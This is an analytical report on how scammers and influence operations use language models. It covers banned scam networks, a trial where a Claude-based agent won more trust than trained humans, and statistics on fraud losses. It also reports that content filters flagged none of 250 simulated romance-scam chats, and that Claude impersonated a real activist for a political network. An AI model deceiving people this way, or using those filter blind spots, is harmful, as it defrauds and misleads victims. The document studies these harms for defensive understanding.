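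OpenAI's investigators found much the same in the scam networks they banned in 2025, which likely came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The networks mostly used ChatGPT for translation, messages and social media posts. OpenAI says they fitted AI into their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. One scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory beds. A Cambodian group invited its targets to WhatsApp chats about investing, where an "expert" and several eager investors seemed to be talking to one another. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and translated it in one block.

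"Date Bait" went further, with adverts that led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked men to choose a type of woman and relationship from a menu, then sent them to Telegram, where human operators and automated messages continued the conversation. Once a man seemed to trust the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The gang, very likely based in Cambodia, also needed ChatGPT to translate between its Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff.

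OpenAI also banned a group it named "False Witness", which preyed on people who had already lost money to a scam. The group posed as at least six invented law firms, as real lawyers and as the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, and offered to recover the losses. The scammers used ChatGPT to forge credentials, including a New York bar membership card, but most often to translate their private chats with victims.

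The interviews and the account records are quite different kinds of evidence, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. But both could miss a gang that had automated everything. The researchers found interviewees through aid groups, survivor networks and existing contacts, which might not lead to such a gang, and OpenAI wouldn't see it if the gang used an open-weight model.

Insiders said gangs hadn't automated more mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying to use a model. The dating-app figures make this plausible. The imagined 117 people would work about 20,000 hours over the two weeks, so a model bill of $11,000 works out at 57 cents an hour. At $5 per million tokens, it would be about $2.80 an hour. A gang that holds its workers captive may well spend less than that on each of them. But gangs could automate more as prices fall, or if police raids make it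 harder to keep hundreds of people in one building. GTG-15001 had no captive workforce, so automation made sense for it sooner.

### Can a model win trust as well as a person?

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the job at all, a question the insiders' objection about price did not settle. They asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation.

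Each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Both kinds of partner followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks, though the chats had to stay platonic. Software timed the AI agent's replies, kept summaries of earlier days and restarted the conversation after a long silence. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

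Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. About ten of those (46%) installed the app for the AI, and about four (18%) did for the human. The volunteers also gave the AI higher overall scores on questionnaires about trust. If they had trusted both partners equally, a gap that large would turn up by chance less than 1% of the time. They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

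The result for trust is firmer than the one for the apps. Ten people said yes to the AI's app and four to the human's, but that gap could be luck, depending on how many said yes to both. If all four who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is about 3% on a standard test. If nobody said yes to both, it is about 18%. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game for the human and a productivity tool for the AI, so some people may have preferred the tool.

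The human partners weren't very strong competition. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice, and that workers in scam compounds have desperate reasons to succeed. The volunteers also had to keep chatting every day, while real targets can stop replying, and many do so early. The trial therefore can't show how many strangers would keep talking to a model after its first message. GTG-15001 is better evidence of that, since its users were free to leave.

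Some volunteers briefly suspected the AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, but it could also mean that people can often spot an AI once they have a reason to look for one.

Software that scans for harmful text is unlikely to give a warning. The researchers also ran three developers' content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting chats. The filters flagged some innocent remarks but correctly identified none of the chats. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, had caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams. Tax scammers make threats and demand money, while the trust-building stage of a romance scam is mostly friendly talk.

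### Phone and video calls

Automated phone calls have also got people to give away sensitive information in controlled tests. Figueiredo and colleagues built the calling system, ViKing, by connecting a language model to synthetic speech and telephone equipment. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a review, reports that the calls succeeded at "substantial rates". The review also covers ScamAgent, a system by Badhe that remembers earlier parts of a conversation and splits a scam into smaller steps.

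The review notes that studies of this kind mostly measured success and cost, and didn't test whether people thought they were talking to a human. A scam that imitates a bank's automated phone line could work even if the voice is obviously synthetic, because people already give their account details to such lines. But in a romance scam, the victim has to believe that the person on the call exists.

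In the compounds, workers routinely use face-swapping software on short video calls meant to prove who they are, so a person still makes the call. GTG-15001 hired gig workers for its calls in April 2026, when it already had Claude for conversation and another model for pictures. The studio may have found live video fakes too unreliable or too expensive, though Anthropic doesn't explain the choice in its account. Automating a video call is also risky, since one visible glitch could waste weeks of chat.

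### Getting the money

GTG-15001 made money from users who bought coins to keep chatting. The app's payment system collected the money automatically, so the group didn't have to talk anyone into a large transfer. This works for small sums, but it probably wouldn't persuade someone to hand over their savings.

Gangs use their best people to get larger sums. In the compounds, low-level workers had to pass a victim to senior specialists once they had won the victim's trust, a step that insiders stressed across all 145 of Gressel and colleagues' accounts. These specialists have to improvise when a victim hesitates, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. They also manage the fake investment site and show early "profits" that the victim can sometimes withdraw. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing this part even if models take over the earlier conversation.

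"Date Bait" also kept people in charge of its final demand, which the scammers called the "kill". They had ChatGPT write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim, and they pasted their messages and letters into it. One letter told a man to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI's caption converts this to $12,000, but at early 2026 exchange rates it is closer to $1,200, so the caption probably has a misplaced decimal point. The scammers' records suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

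None of the experiments took money from anyone, so their success rates aren't loss rates. For a click on a phishing link to become a loss, the person still has to enter a password, the attacker has to get something valuable with it, and the bank has to let the payment through. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten people who clicked gave up a password and one in ten stolen passwords led to a loss. A 54% click rate would then produce about five losses per thousand emails, and the control group's 12% would produce about one.

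The ratio between two emails' click rates is more useful than either rate alone. Raising the click rate from 12% to 54% would multiply losses by 4.5 if the later steps of the scam worked equally well on everyone who clicked. They might not, because someone who clicks only on a very convincing email may also become suspicious when a page asks for a password. Real emails must also get past filters, which stopped nearly all of the Storm botnet's spam at the large providers.

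The app installations raise a similar problem, because the volunteers had little to lose by trying a free app and no reason to ask a friend about it first. Gressel and colleagues say their installation rate reflects "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss". People about to send money to a stranger sometimes do ask for advice, and some of them ask a model. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. That ratio doesn't show that protection outweighs harm, because a person who checks a message mainly protects themselves, while one scam script can go to thousands of people.

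The trust experiment suggests that the quality of the conversation won't hold scammers back much. The limit could then be the number of people who take the money. If a model took over all the chatting in the Myanmar division, the gang could save the cost of about 260 of its 300 workers straight away. That would leave about 39 people (13%), only some of whom handle victims. To rob ten times as many people, the gang would need many more of these specialists, unless the current ones have a lot of spare time. A scam that collects small payments through an app doesn't have this limit, so it can grow as long as its adverts keep bringing in new users.

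## Do fraud statistics show a rise caused by AI?

Losses from internet crime reported in the United States have doubled since 2022, but the statistics can't show how much of that rise AI caused. The most detailed figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people and businesses report online crime. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The center labelled 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of about $893 million (4.3% of the total).

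Losses rose by about $4.3 billion in a year. Even if AI had caused all the losses labeled AI-related, and there had been no such losses in 2024, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase. That calculation assumes the label covers every crime in which AI played a part, which it almost certainly doesn't.

### How a complaint comes to count as AI-related

The FBI applies the label when a complaint mentions artificial intelligence. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the type of crime. The definition doesn't require anyone to examine the scammer's messages or find out what software was used to write them.

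Someone who loses money to a well-written email has no reason to mention AI when reporting it. The AI label appears on only 0.4% of phishing complaints and 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money. It appears on 6% of complaints about investment scams, which may use fake videos of celebrities. A model can help with all three, but a strange-looking video is much easier to recognize as AI-generated than a model's prose.

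The label can also overstate AI's role. A victim may mention AI because a fake investment firm advertised an "AI trading system" that doesn't exist, because they wrongly guessed that a caller's voice was cloned, or because they asked a chatbot whether the offer was genuine. The published tables don't separate these cases from scams run with the help of AI.

The FBI thinks AI-related fraud is heavily undercounted. Investment scams labelled as AI-related cost victims $632 million, out of more than $8 billion for all investment scams, and the FBI takes this gap to show that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the same gap would appear if most investment scams didn't use AI.

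The FBI's table of AI-related complaints by crime type adds up to 13,496, which leaves out 8,868 complaints, about 40% of the total. The gap is unexplained. Every complaint with the label should have a crime type, because the FBI says the label becomes available only after somebody has selected one. The shares for phishing and the other crimes above may therefore be somewhat too low.

### Asking people who never complained

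Surveys can reach victims who don't go to the authorities. For *United States of Scams* (2026), produced with the Stop Scams Alliance, Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. About 6% said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, and their average loss was $4,371. Scaled up to all adults, that comes to roughly $68 billion. Gallup compares this with the $16 billion in losses that people reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in fiscal year 2025.

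Gallup's $68 billion estimate is based on the losses of about 300 people, and a few very large losses pull the average up. Half of the scams reported to Gallup, including those on other household members, cost $500 or less. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in who was sampled, runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Another survey could therefore produce a total tens of billions of dollars higher or lower even if crime hadn't changed.

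Gallup also asked 472 scammed households whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake (a fake image, video or recording of a person), and 12% said yes. Sampling error alone could put the true share between about 9% and 15%. This is a share of scams, not of losses, so multiplying it by $68 billion wouldn't give the cost of AI fraud. Like the FBI's label, it depends on what victims noticed, and Gallup warns that AI may be hard for them to detect. Gallup's share is probably higher than the FBI's partly because Gallup asked every victim about AI, while the FBI applies its label only when somebody mentions AI.

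Victims in the survey reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They reported 20% of scams that cost them at least $2,000, but just 3% of those that cost under $125. Federal statistics are therefore most likely to miss scams that take a little money from each of many people. If AI has mainly added small thefts, as the low cost of each attempt would suggest, much of its effect could be unreported.

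Other estimates of American losses vary even more. A survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit whose members include banks and technology companies, found losses of about $37 billion, according to American Banker's *Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses*. That is near the bottom of Gallup's range. Banks, phone companies and Meta helped to fund Gallup's study, while GASA worked with an identity-protection company. But the two studies also used different methods, so the gap may not be due to their funders.

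The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* estimates losses of $148.2 billion by multiplying the FBI's total by 7.1 to account for unreported crimes. The same multiplier would raise AI-related losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion but leave their share of the total at 4.3%, so it adds no information about AI. Using one multiplier for every loss is also doubtful, because people report large losses much more often than small ones.

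GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2025) estimates global scam losses for 2025 at $442 billion, based on an online survey of 46,000 adults. The figure has also appeared in news coverage as $422 billion. PYMNTS has $422 billion in its headline but $442 billion in its text.

| Source | Period | Who it covers | Method | Losses | AI share, where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2025 | People and businesses that complained, mostly American | Complaints | $20.9 billion | 2.2% of complaints, 4.3% of losses |
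| FTC, cited by Gallup | Fiscal 2025 | People whose fraud reports reached the FTC | Complaints | $16 billion | – |
| Gallup | 2025 | American adults | Survey of 5,173 | $68 billion | 12% of scams |
| GASA, cited by American Banker | Previous year | Americans | Survey | $37 billion | – |
| GASA | 12 months before the 2025 survey | Adults in 42 markets | Survey of 46,000 | $442 billion | – |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. They also count different things. Gallup leaves out identity theft and card fraud unless they involved deceiving the victim, while the FBI includes extortion, data breaches and losses by companies.

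### When the method changes more than the crime

GASA has published global figures for several years, but they don't form a usable trend. GASA's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) put losses at $1.03 trillion, more than twice the next year's $442 billion. Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%* concludes that the measurements are worthless. That is harsh, but a real fall of that size in one year would have been extraordinary, especially while AI tools were spreading.

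GASA tightened its method in 2026, as *Measuring What Matters* explains. People who had lost money picked a range before giving an exact amount, and those with larger losses had to confirm their answers. GASA threw out contradictory answers and most losses larger than the household's annual income. These checks matter because a single respondent who types an extra zero can add a lot to a national total. GASA's estimate for France depends on 129 people who lost an average of €1,573. The worked example contains some kind of error, since its figures for victims and average loss multiply to €4.56 billion, not the €4.65 billion GASA gives.

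Such changes had a large effect on New Zealand's estimate. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) reports that estimated losses fell to about a sixth of the previous year's NZ$3 billion after the method changed. The new total is based on 90 survey answers. Over the same period, the share of adults who encountered a scam rose from 82% to 83%.

The share of adults worldwide who said they had lost money to a scam fell from 23% in the 2025 survey to 9% in 2026, according to GASA's press release *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026). The 2026 survey asked stricter questions, which could explain much of the drop. The press release gives the share of adults who encountered a scam as 64%, while the web page for GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026) gives 75%. The 64% figure fits the other results better, because 55% of those who encountered a scam interacted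 with it and 26% of those who interacted lost money, which works out to 9% of all adults.

The survey also found that scammers finished one in five scams within a day of first contact, while the Bloomberg claim is that nearly two-thirds of victims pay within 24 hours. Quick scams may therefore be less common than the Bloomberg claim suggests. When estimates differ this much, a 10% or 20% rise caused by AI would be impossible to see.

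### More attempts, more victims or bigger losses?

Reported losses can rise because there are more victims, because each victim loses more or because more victims file reports. The FBI's tables only partly separate these causes. Among complaints with a listed crime type, the number rose by about 18% from 2024 to 2025, while the average loss rose by about 7%. Most of the increase in losses therefore came from more complaints. This is consistent with a higher volume of fraud, but the figures vary greatly by crime type.

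| Crime type | Complaints, 2024 to 2025 | Total losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | +52% | +32% | −14% |
| Government impersonation | +87% | +97% | +5% |
| Tech support | +33% | +46% | +10% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | +29% | +38% | +7% |
| Business email compromise | +16% | +10% | −5% |
| Phishing | −1% | +208% | +211% |

Investment scams best fit the pattern expected if attempts became cheaper. Complaints rose by half while the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500, which could happen if gangs had started to pursue people with less money. But the same would happen if people with smaller losses became more willing to complain, or if victims noticed the scam earlier. In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. If all 3,780 then filed complaints,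 they would account for about 15% of the rise in investment complaints.

Phishing complaints fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, although they might be expected to rise if AI had greatly increased the number of phishing messages reaching people. The security company Zscaler also saw less phishing activity in 2024 and 2025. But reported phishing losses rose more than elevenfold, from $19 million in 2023 to $216 million in 2025. Phishers may have chosen richer targets or written more convincing messages, possibly with AI. A few large cases, or a change in how analysts sort complaints, could also explain the rise.

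Surveys measure scam attempts better than complaints do, though still only roughly. In Gallup's survey, 41% of American adults said they faced scam attempts at least once a day in 2025. An AP-NORC poll a few weeks later found that most Americans faced them that often, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). Based on Gallup's lower figure, those adults alone would have received at least 40 billion attempts that year. Gallup estimates that there were about 15 million victims. If each fell for one scam, at most about one attempt in 2,600 succeeded.

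That gives a rough ceiling for the conversion rate, but it covers a single year, so it can't show a trend. New Zealand has two years of figures, but they count anyone who encountered at least one scam, so a person who gets ten scam texts a day counts the same as a person who gets one a year. The number of messages there could have doubled with hardly any effect on the 83% figure.

Losses reported to the FBI grew faster before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 than after. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of about 57% a year, and then grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. AI may still have had an effect, because growth might have slowed even more without it, but something else was clearly pushing losses up. Cryptocurrency is one candidate, since complaints that mention it made up $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses.

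In Australia, by contrast, reported losses have fallen by 29.7% since their peak of A$3.1 billion in 2022, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. They were A$2.18 billion in 2025, according to the centre's *Targeting scams*. Scammers could use the same models against Australians as against Americans, so cheap AI doesn't make reported losses rise everywhere. Australian losses might still have fallen further without it, and comparing only 2022 with 2025 could hide a rise in between.

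### Do scams that use AI earn more?

In the FBI's data, the average AI-related complaint involves a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. This difference alone doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer earns.

AI-related complaints have a higher average loss than other complaints, but about two-thirds of the gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment scams, which cost victims far more than most other crimes, make up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of the others. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss is about $145,000 with the AI label and $117,000 without it. For all other complaints combined, it is $14,500 with the label and $13,000 without. For romance scams the gap is reversed, with an average loss of about $30,000 for AI-related complaints and $40,000 for the rest.

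The remaining gap isn't necessarily an effect of AI. Someone who has lost $145,000 may write a longer and more careful complaint than someone who has lost $500, and people who write more have more chances to mention AI.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reports that scams with payment links to sellers of AI tools earn several times more than scams without such links. This evidence has an advantage over complaints because it relies on scammers' purchases rather than victims' suspicions.

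Large operations buy more of everything, so they are also more likely to buy AI tools. Suppose there are 10 large gangs that earn $5 million each and 90 small ones that earn $200,000 each, and AI tools make no difference to anyone's income. If eight of the large gangs and ten of the small ones buy the tools, the buyers earn an average of $2.3 million and the others about $320,000. That is a sevenfold difference, and it comes entirely from the size of the gangs.

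Tracing payments could add to this bias. A large gang makes more payments, so at least one is more likely to lead to a known seller. Scammers who use a free chatbot, a stolen key or an ordinary credit card would be put in the group without a link, even if they use AI heavily. That mistake could skew the comparison in either direction, depending on how much those scammers earn.

Large gangs may also get more out of AI tools, in which case the tools would explain part of the difference in earnings. A gang that already has people to take payments and move the money can handle the extra victims, while a lone scammer may have nobody to do so. To find out, Chainalysis or somebody with similar data would have to follow the same operations before and after they bought AI tools, and compare them with operations of the same size that hadn't yet bought any. A jump in earnings right after the purchase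 would be much better evidence that the tools helped than a difference between buyers and non-buyers. If earnings were already climbing before the purchase, the gang may have bought the tools because it was growing.

Even a real jump in a scam gang's earnings wouldn't show how AI caused it. Blockchain records show payments but not messages, so investigators can't use them to count how many people the gang approached. The records could show a larger loss per victim, if investigators can tell one victim's payments from another's.

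### Data that could show an AI effect

Phone companies, email providers and social networks handle the scam attempts that crime statistics leave out. A useful count would include every scam message they identified, whether they blocked it or found it later. A count of blocked messages alone could rise just because a filter improved. The companies could also record how many messages are near-copies of one another. If the total stays flat while the share of near-copies falls, AI may be changing the quality or variety of attempts without increasing their number.

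Comparing scams across languages is a more direct test. AI translation should help scammers most in languages few of them speak. Suppose scam messages in Finnish quadruple after good translation becomes cheap, while those in English only double. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, translation accounts for the extra doubling in Finnish. That assumption may be wrong, because gangs also move between countries for other reasons, such as banks in one country getting better at stopping payments. Comparing written scams with crimes in the same country that need little language, such as copying payment cards, would help separate the two explanations.

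The dates on which scammers gain or lose access to a model could help too. OpenAI and Anthropic know when they banned a scam network, and a messaging platform may know how many messages that network sent before and after the ban. If messages dropped sharply in the days after the ban and recovered only when the network found another model, that would be good evidence that its volume depended on AI. If the network kept sending messages at the same rate, it either had a replacement ready or didn't need the model much. The developer and the platform would have to match their records to run this test, and it works best when the platform didn't remove the network's accounts at the same time as the ban.

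## Do mass-produced influence operations reach anyone?

Most of the AI-assisted influence operations that developers have caught drew little or no visible response from real people. The clearest exceptions published through broadcasters and news outlets that already had an audience. AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, but operators still need a way to reach people.

According to Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained*, Taiwanese security officials reportedly found over half a million manipulated or AI-generated posts in early 2025 that they linked to a Chinese campaign. That count indicates a lot of activity, but not how many people in Taiwan saw the posts, let alone believed them.

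### The Breakout Scale

In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020), then at the social media analysis company Graphika, set out a way to compare influence operations while they are still running. This is difficult partly because investigators rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve. For example, in May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, secretly organized two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. The operators may have been pleased to get anyone onto the street from 5,500 miles away, or disappointed that there was no fight.

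Audience totals can also mislead. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the agency's posts, but someone who scrolled past one post counts the same in that total as someone who read dozens. Nimmo instead looks at whether a message spreads from the community where the operators planted it to others, which he calls a breakout.

| Category | What has to happen | One of Nimmo's examples |
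|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and then died |
| Two | It spreads on one platform, or appears on several without spreading | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| Three | It spreads on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
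| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Newspaper articles that embedded the Russian agency's tweets |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | An actor sharing a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Resignations after Russia leaked Democratic Party emails |

An operation's category can rise or fall over time. It measures how far a message has spread, and a message can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. Hostile coverage counts as spread, because an article attacking a fake account still introduces it to new readers.

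An operation can move up from the lowest category to the next through effort alone. One that everybody ignores on X is in Category One, but it moves to Category Two if its operators also open accounts on Facebook that everybody ignores.

### Thousands of articles and few readers

The French advertising agency mentioned earlier shows how much one Claude account can produce. Anthropic traced the operation, which it calls GTG-54002, to a firm named LKM Company. The operators registered about 70 fake news websites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and gave each one a matching X account. More than 250 other fake accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, helped promote the articles, which carried the bylines of journalists who didn't exist.

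The websites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Claude wrote some from scratch and produced others by rewriting real journalism. Sometimes it slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, or added politics to a story that had none. The operation supported whichever side was paying and mainly targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

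The websites' coordination became visible on September 11, 2025, when they published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Only 318 of the network's articles (under 4%) were about Congo, yet its Congo page was its most popular account at that time. Even that popularity is weak evidence of real readers, since most of the fake personas that followed the network in its first weeks also had ties to Congo. Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had a stake in the conflict, but it couldn't confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

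Most of the articles drew little visible engagement. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because it found no spread beyond the network's own websites and accounts. It also says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, so nobody knows how many readers the sites would have had after a year or two.

GTG-84005, a platform aimed at Malaysia, was also in Category Two. Anthropic links it to an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, which sold access to it. The platform combined about a thousand fake X accounts with a fake news site and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboards showed millions of views and likes, but those figures came from the operators' own software, which was built partly to inflate them. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, which could be delivered without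 any Malaysian reading anything.

OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two campaigns that probably came from China. One posted comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. The other criticized American tariffs and technology policy, and fake accounts connected to it claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which OpenAI says is false. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout by the first campaign and put the second in Category One. The company has an obvious interest in both subjects, but exaggerating the campaigns' success would have made them look more threatening, so its finding that hardly anybody noticed them is fairly credible.

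| Operation | Output | Category | Sign of a real audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts (GTG-54004) | Batches of exactly 50 tweets | One | None found |
| Tariff campaign | Short comments and cartoons | One | Little or none |
| French advertising agency (GTG-54002) | At least 8,913 articles | Two | Little |
| Malaysian platform (GTG-84005) | About 1,000 accounts and a news site | Two | None confirmed |
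| Bangladeshi fake news (GTG-54006) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three | None found beyond the channels that carried it |
| Central African radio (GTG-04001) | Daily broadcasts | Four | A radio station and local news outlets |

Anthropic's rating of the Bangladeshi operation looks high. One operator used 29 Claude accounts to invent news for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because it found matching videos on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Nimmo's definition would put it in Category Two unless outsiders ran those channels.

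### An audience that was already there

The operation in the Central African Republic started with a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write scripts and posts for the station. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had created and funded it in 2017. The operator supplied the talking points, which mostly praised the government and Wagner and attacked France. Claude turned them into copy that read like a local journalist's work.

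The station broadcast this material every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. Anthropic therefore put the operation in Category Four. Nimmo intended that category for messages that break out into the mainstream media, whereas this operation had its own station from the start. The rating still shows that ordinary people could hear the material, but Anthropic gives no figure for how many listened.

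AI also helped run the station. Claude wrote staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it wrote criteria for scoring staff articles. The operators scored the articles, and Claude then recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. This help could let a small team fill more airtime, but it doesn't explain why people listened to 98.9 FM.

Four other accounts produced copy for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. One post that matched Claude's text got about 2,000 views on Telegram, and at least one piece of copy aired. Anthropic couldn't tell what share of the outlets' output involved Claude. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that influence has to be judged by comparing people's behavior with what they would probably have done otherwise. If RT's staff would have written similar propaganda for the same slot, Claude may have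 saved them work without adding any influence.

### What one website gained from AI

Threat reports describe what operators did with AI but rarely what they could do without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for DCWeekly.org, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. The paper uses a nearly complete record of the site's articles from before and after the site adopted a language model.

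Until September 2023, the operators mostly copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit, an American partisan outlet, and RT. From September 20, the wording of their articles no longer matched anything online, although the facts, quotations and pictures often still did. One article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained leftover notes about the slant the operators wanted.

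Wack and colleagues analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as it had during the busier period beforehand. Output had slumped in the two months just before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase. After the switch, the articles also covered a wider range of topics, with many more about guns and crime.

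Copying an article takes only seconds, so the model probably raised output by giving the operators more articles to use, rather than by saving time. Without it, they could only copy articles that already had the right slant, and they relied on a few highly partisan sites for those. With it, they could rewrite a mainstream story to sound cynical about NATO, or translate a Russian one. They also used AI to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

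The model may not have caused the whole increase. Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes inside the operation, and Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which gave news sites more to publish.

To find out whether quality had suffered, they randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Participants read an article, then rated how much they agreed with its main claim and how credible the website seemed. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and participants rated the site about equally credible in both periods. An earlier experiment, reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), also found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda.

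In both experiments, participants had agreed to read the text, but a real propaganda site has to find its own readers. DC Weekly's best-known success had little to do with the number of articles it published. The site helped spread more than a dozen carefully invented stories, including one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media, which would be enough for Category Five.

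Wack and colleagues think the other articles mainly served to make the site look like a real news outlet. If so, more volume would help only up to a point. Seeing 30 recent articles on the homepage may reassure someone who clicked on the yacht story, but that reader is unlikely to notice whether there are another 3,000.

### Does anyone want more misinformation?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because supply was never the main limit. Producing more misinformation would increase consumption only if people wanted more than they could already find, which doesn't seem to be true. False stories are free and plentiful, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. Most are read by a small group of very active users who are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. Using language models to write more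 stories doesn't by itself create more such users or give anyone more time to read.

Better-written misinformation faces a similar problem. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, and AI can help those outlets too. To give misinformation the advantage, AI would have to improve its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it improves the appeal of reliable news. Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that tailoring messages to individuals will matter much, because the bottleneck is the cost of reaching people, which a better message doesn't lower.

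Much of the later evidence fits this argument, including the French agency's 8,913 mostly ignored articles. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI didn't have the large effects people had predicted.

Most of the evidence for this argument, however, comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that the effects could be larger elsewhere. Several of the operations that Anthropic found targeted places outside that group, such as the Central African Republic and rural Bangladesh.

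They also set aside, as entirely speculative, the possibility that chatbots might befriend people on a large scale and then feed them misinformation. The dating-app studio has since used chatbots to befriend at least 25,000 people for money. A smaller political case, GTG-84006, involved both befriending people and feeding them misinformation. A network that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to Claude. The network's impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once.

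### A crowd of fake people

People also pick up opinions from what others seem to think. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could fake this apparent agreement. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. If hundreds of seemingly independent people agree, a reader may come to see their view as normal without reading any false articles.

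How much fake supporters shift apparent opinion should depend on how many genuine people are commenting. Suppose 40% of genuine commenters support a policy, and an operator adds 250 fake supporters. In a town forum with 200 genuine commenters, apparent support rises from 40% to 73%. In a national debate with 200,000, it stays at about 40%. A swarm would therefore have more effect by joining many small communities than by joining a large one. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to be good at this because they could map social networks and imitate each group's way of talking. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) presents hypothetical scenarios of this happening in African online communities.

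The demand argument doesn't fully address this worry, because people don't have to seek out a swarm's comments, which can appear under posts they already read. But the comments still have to be somewhere that people look, and 250 fake accounts discussing a fake website's articles mostly reach one another.

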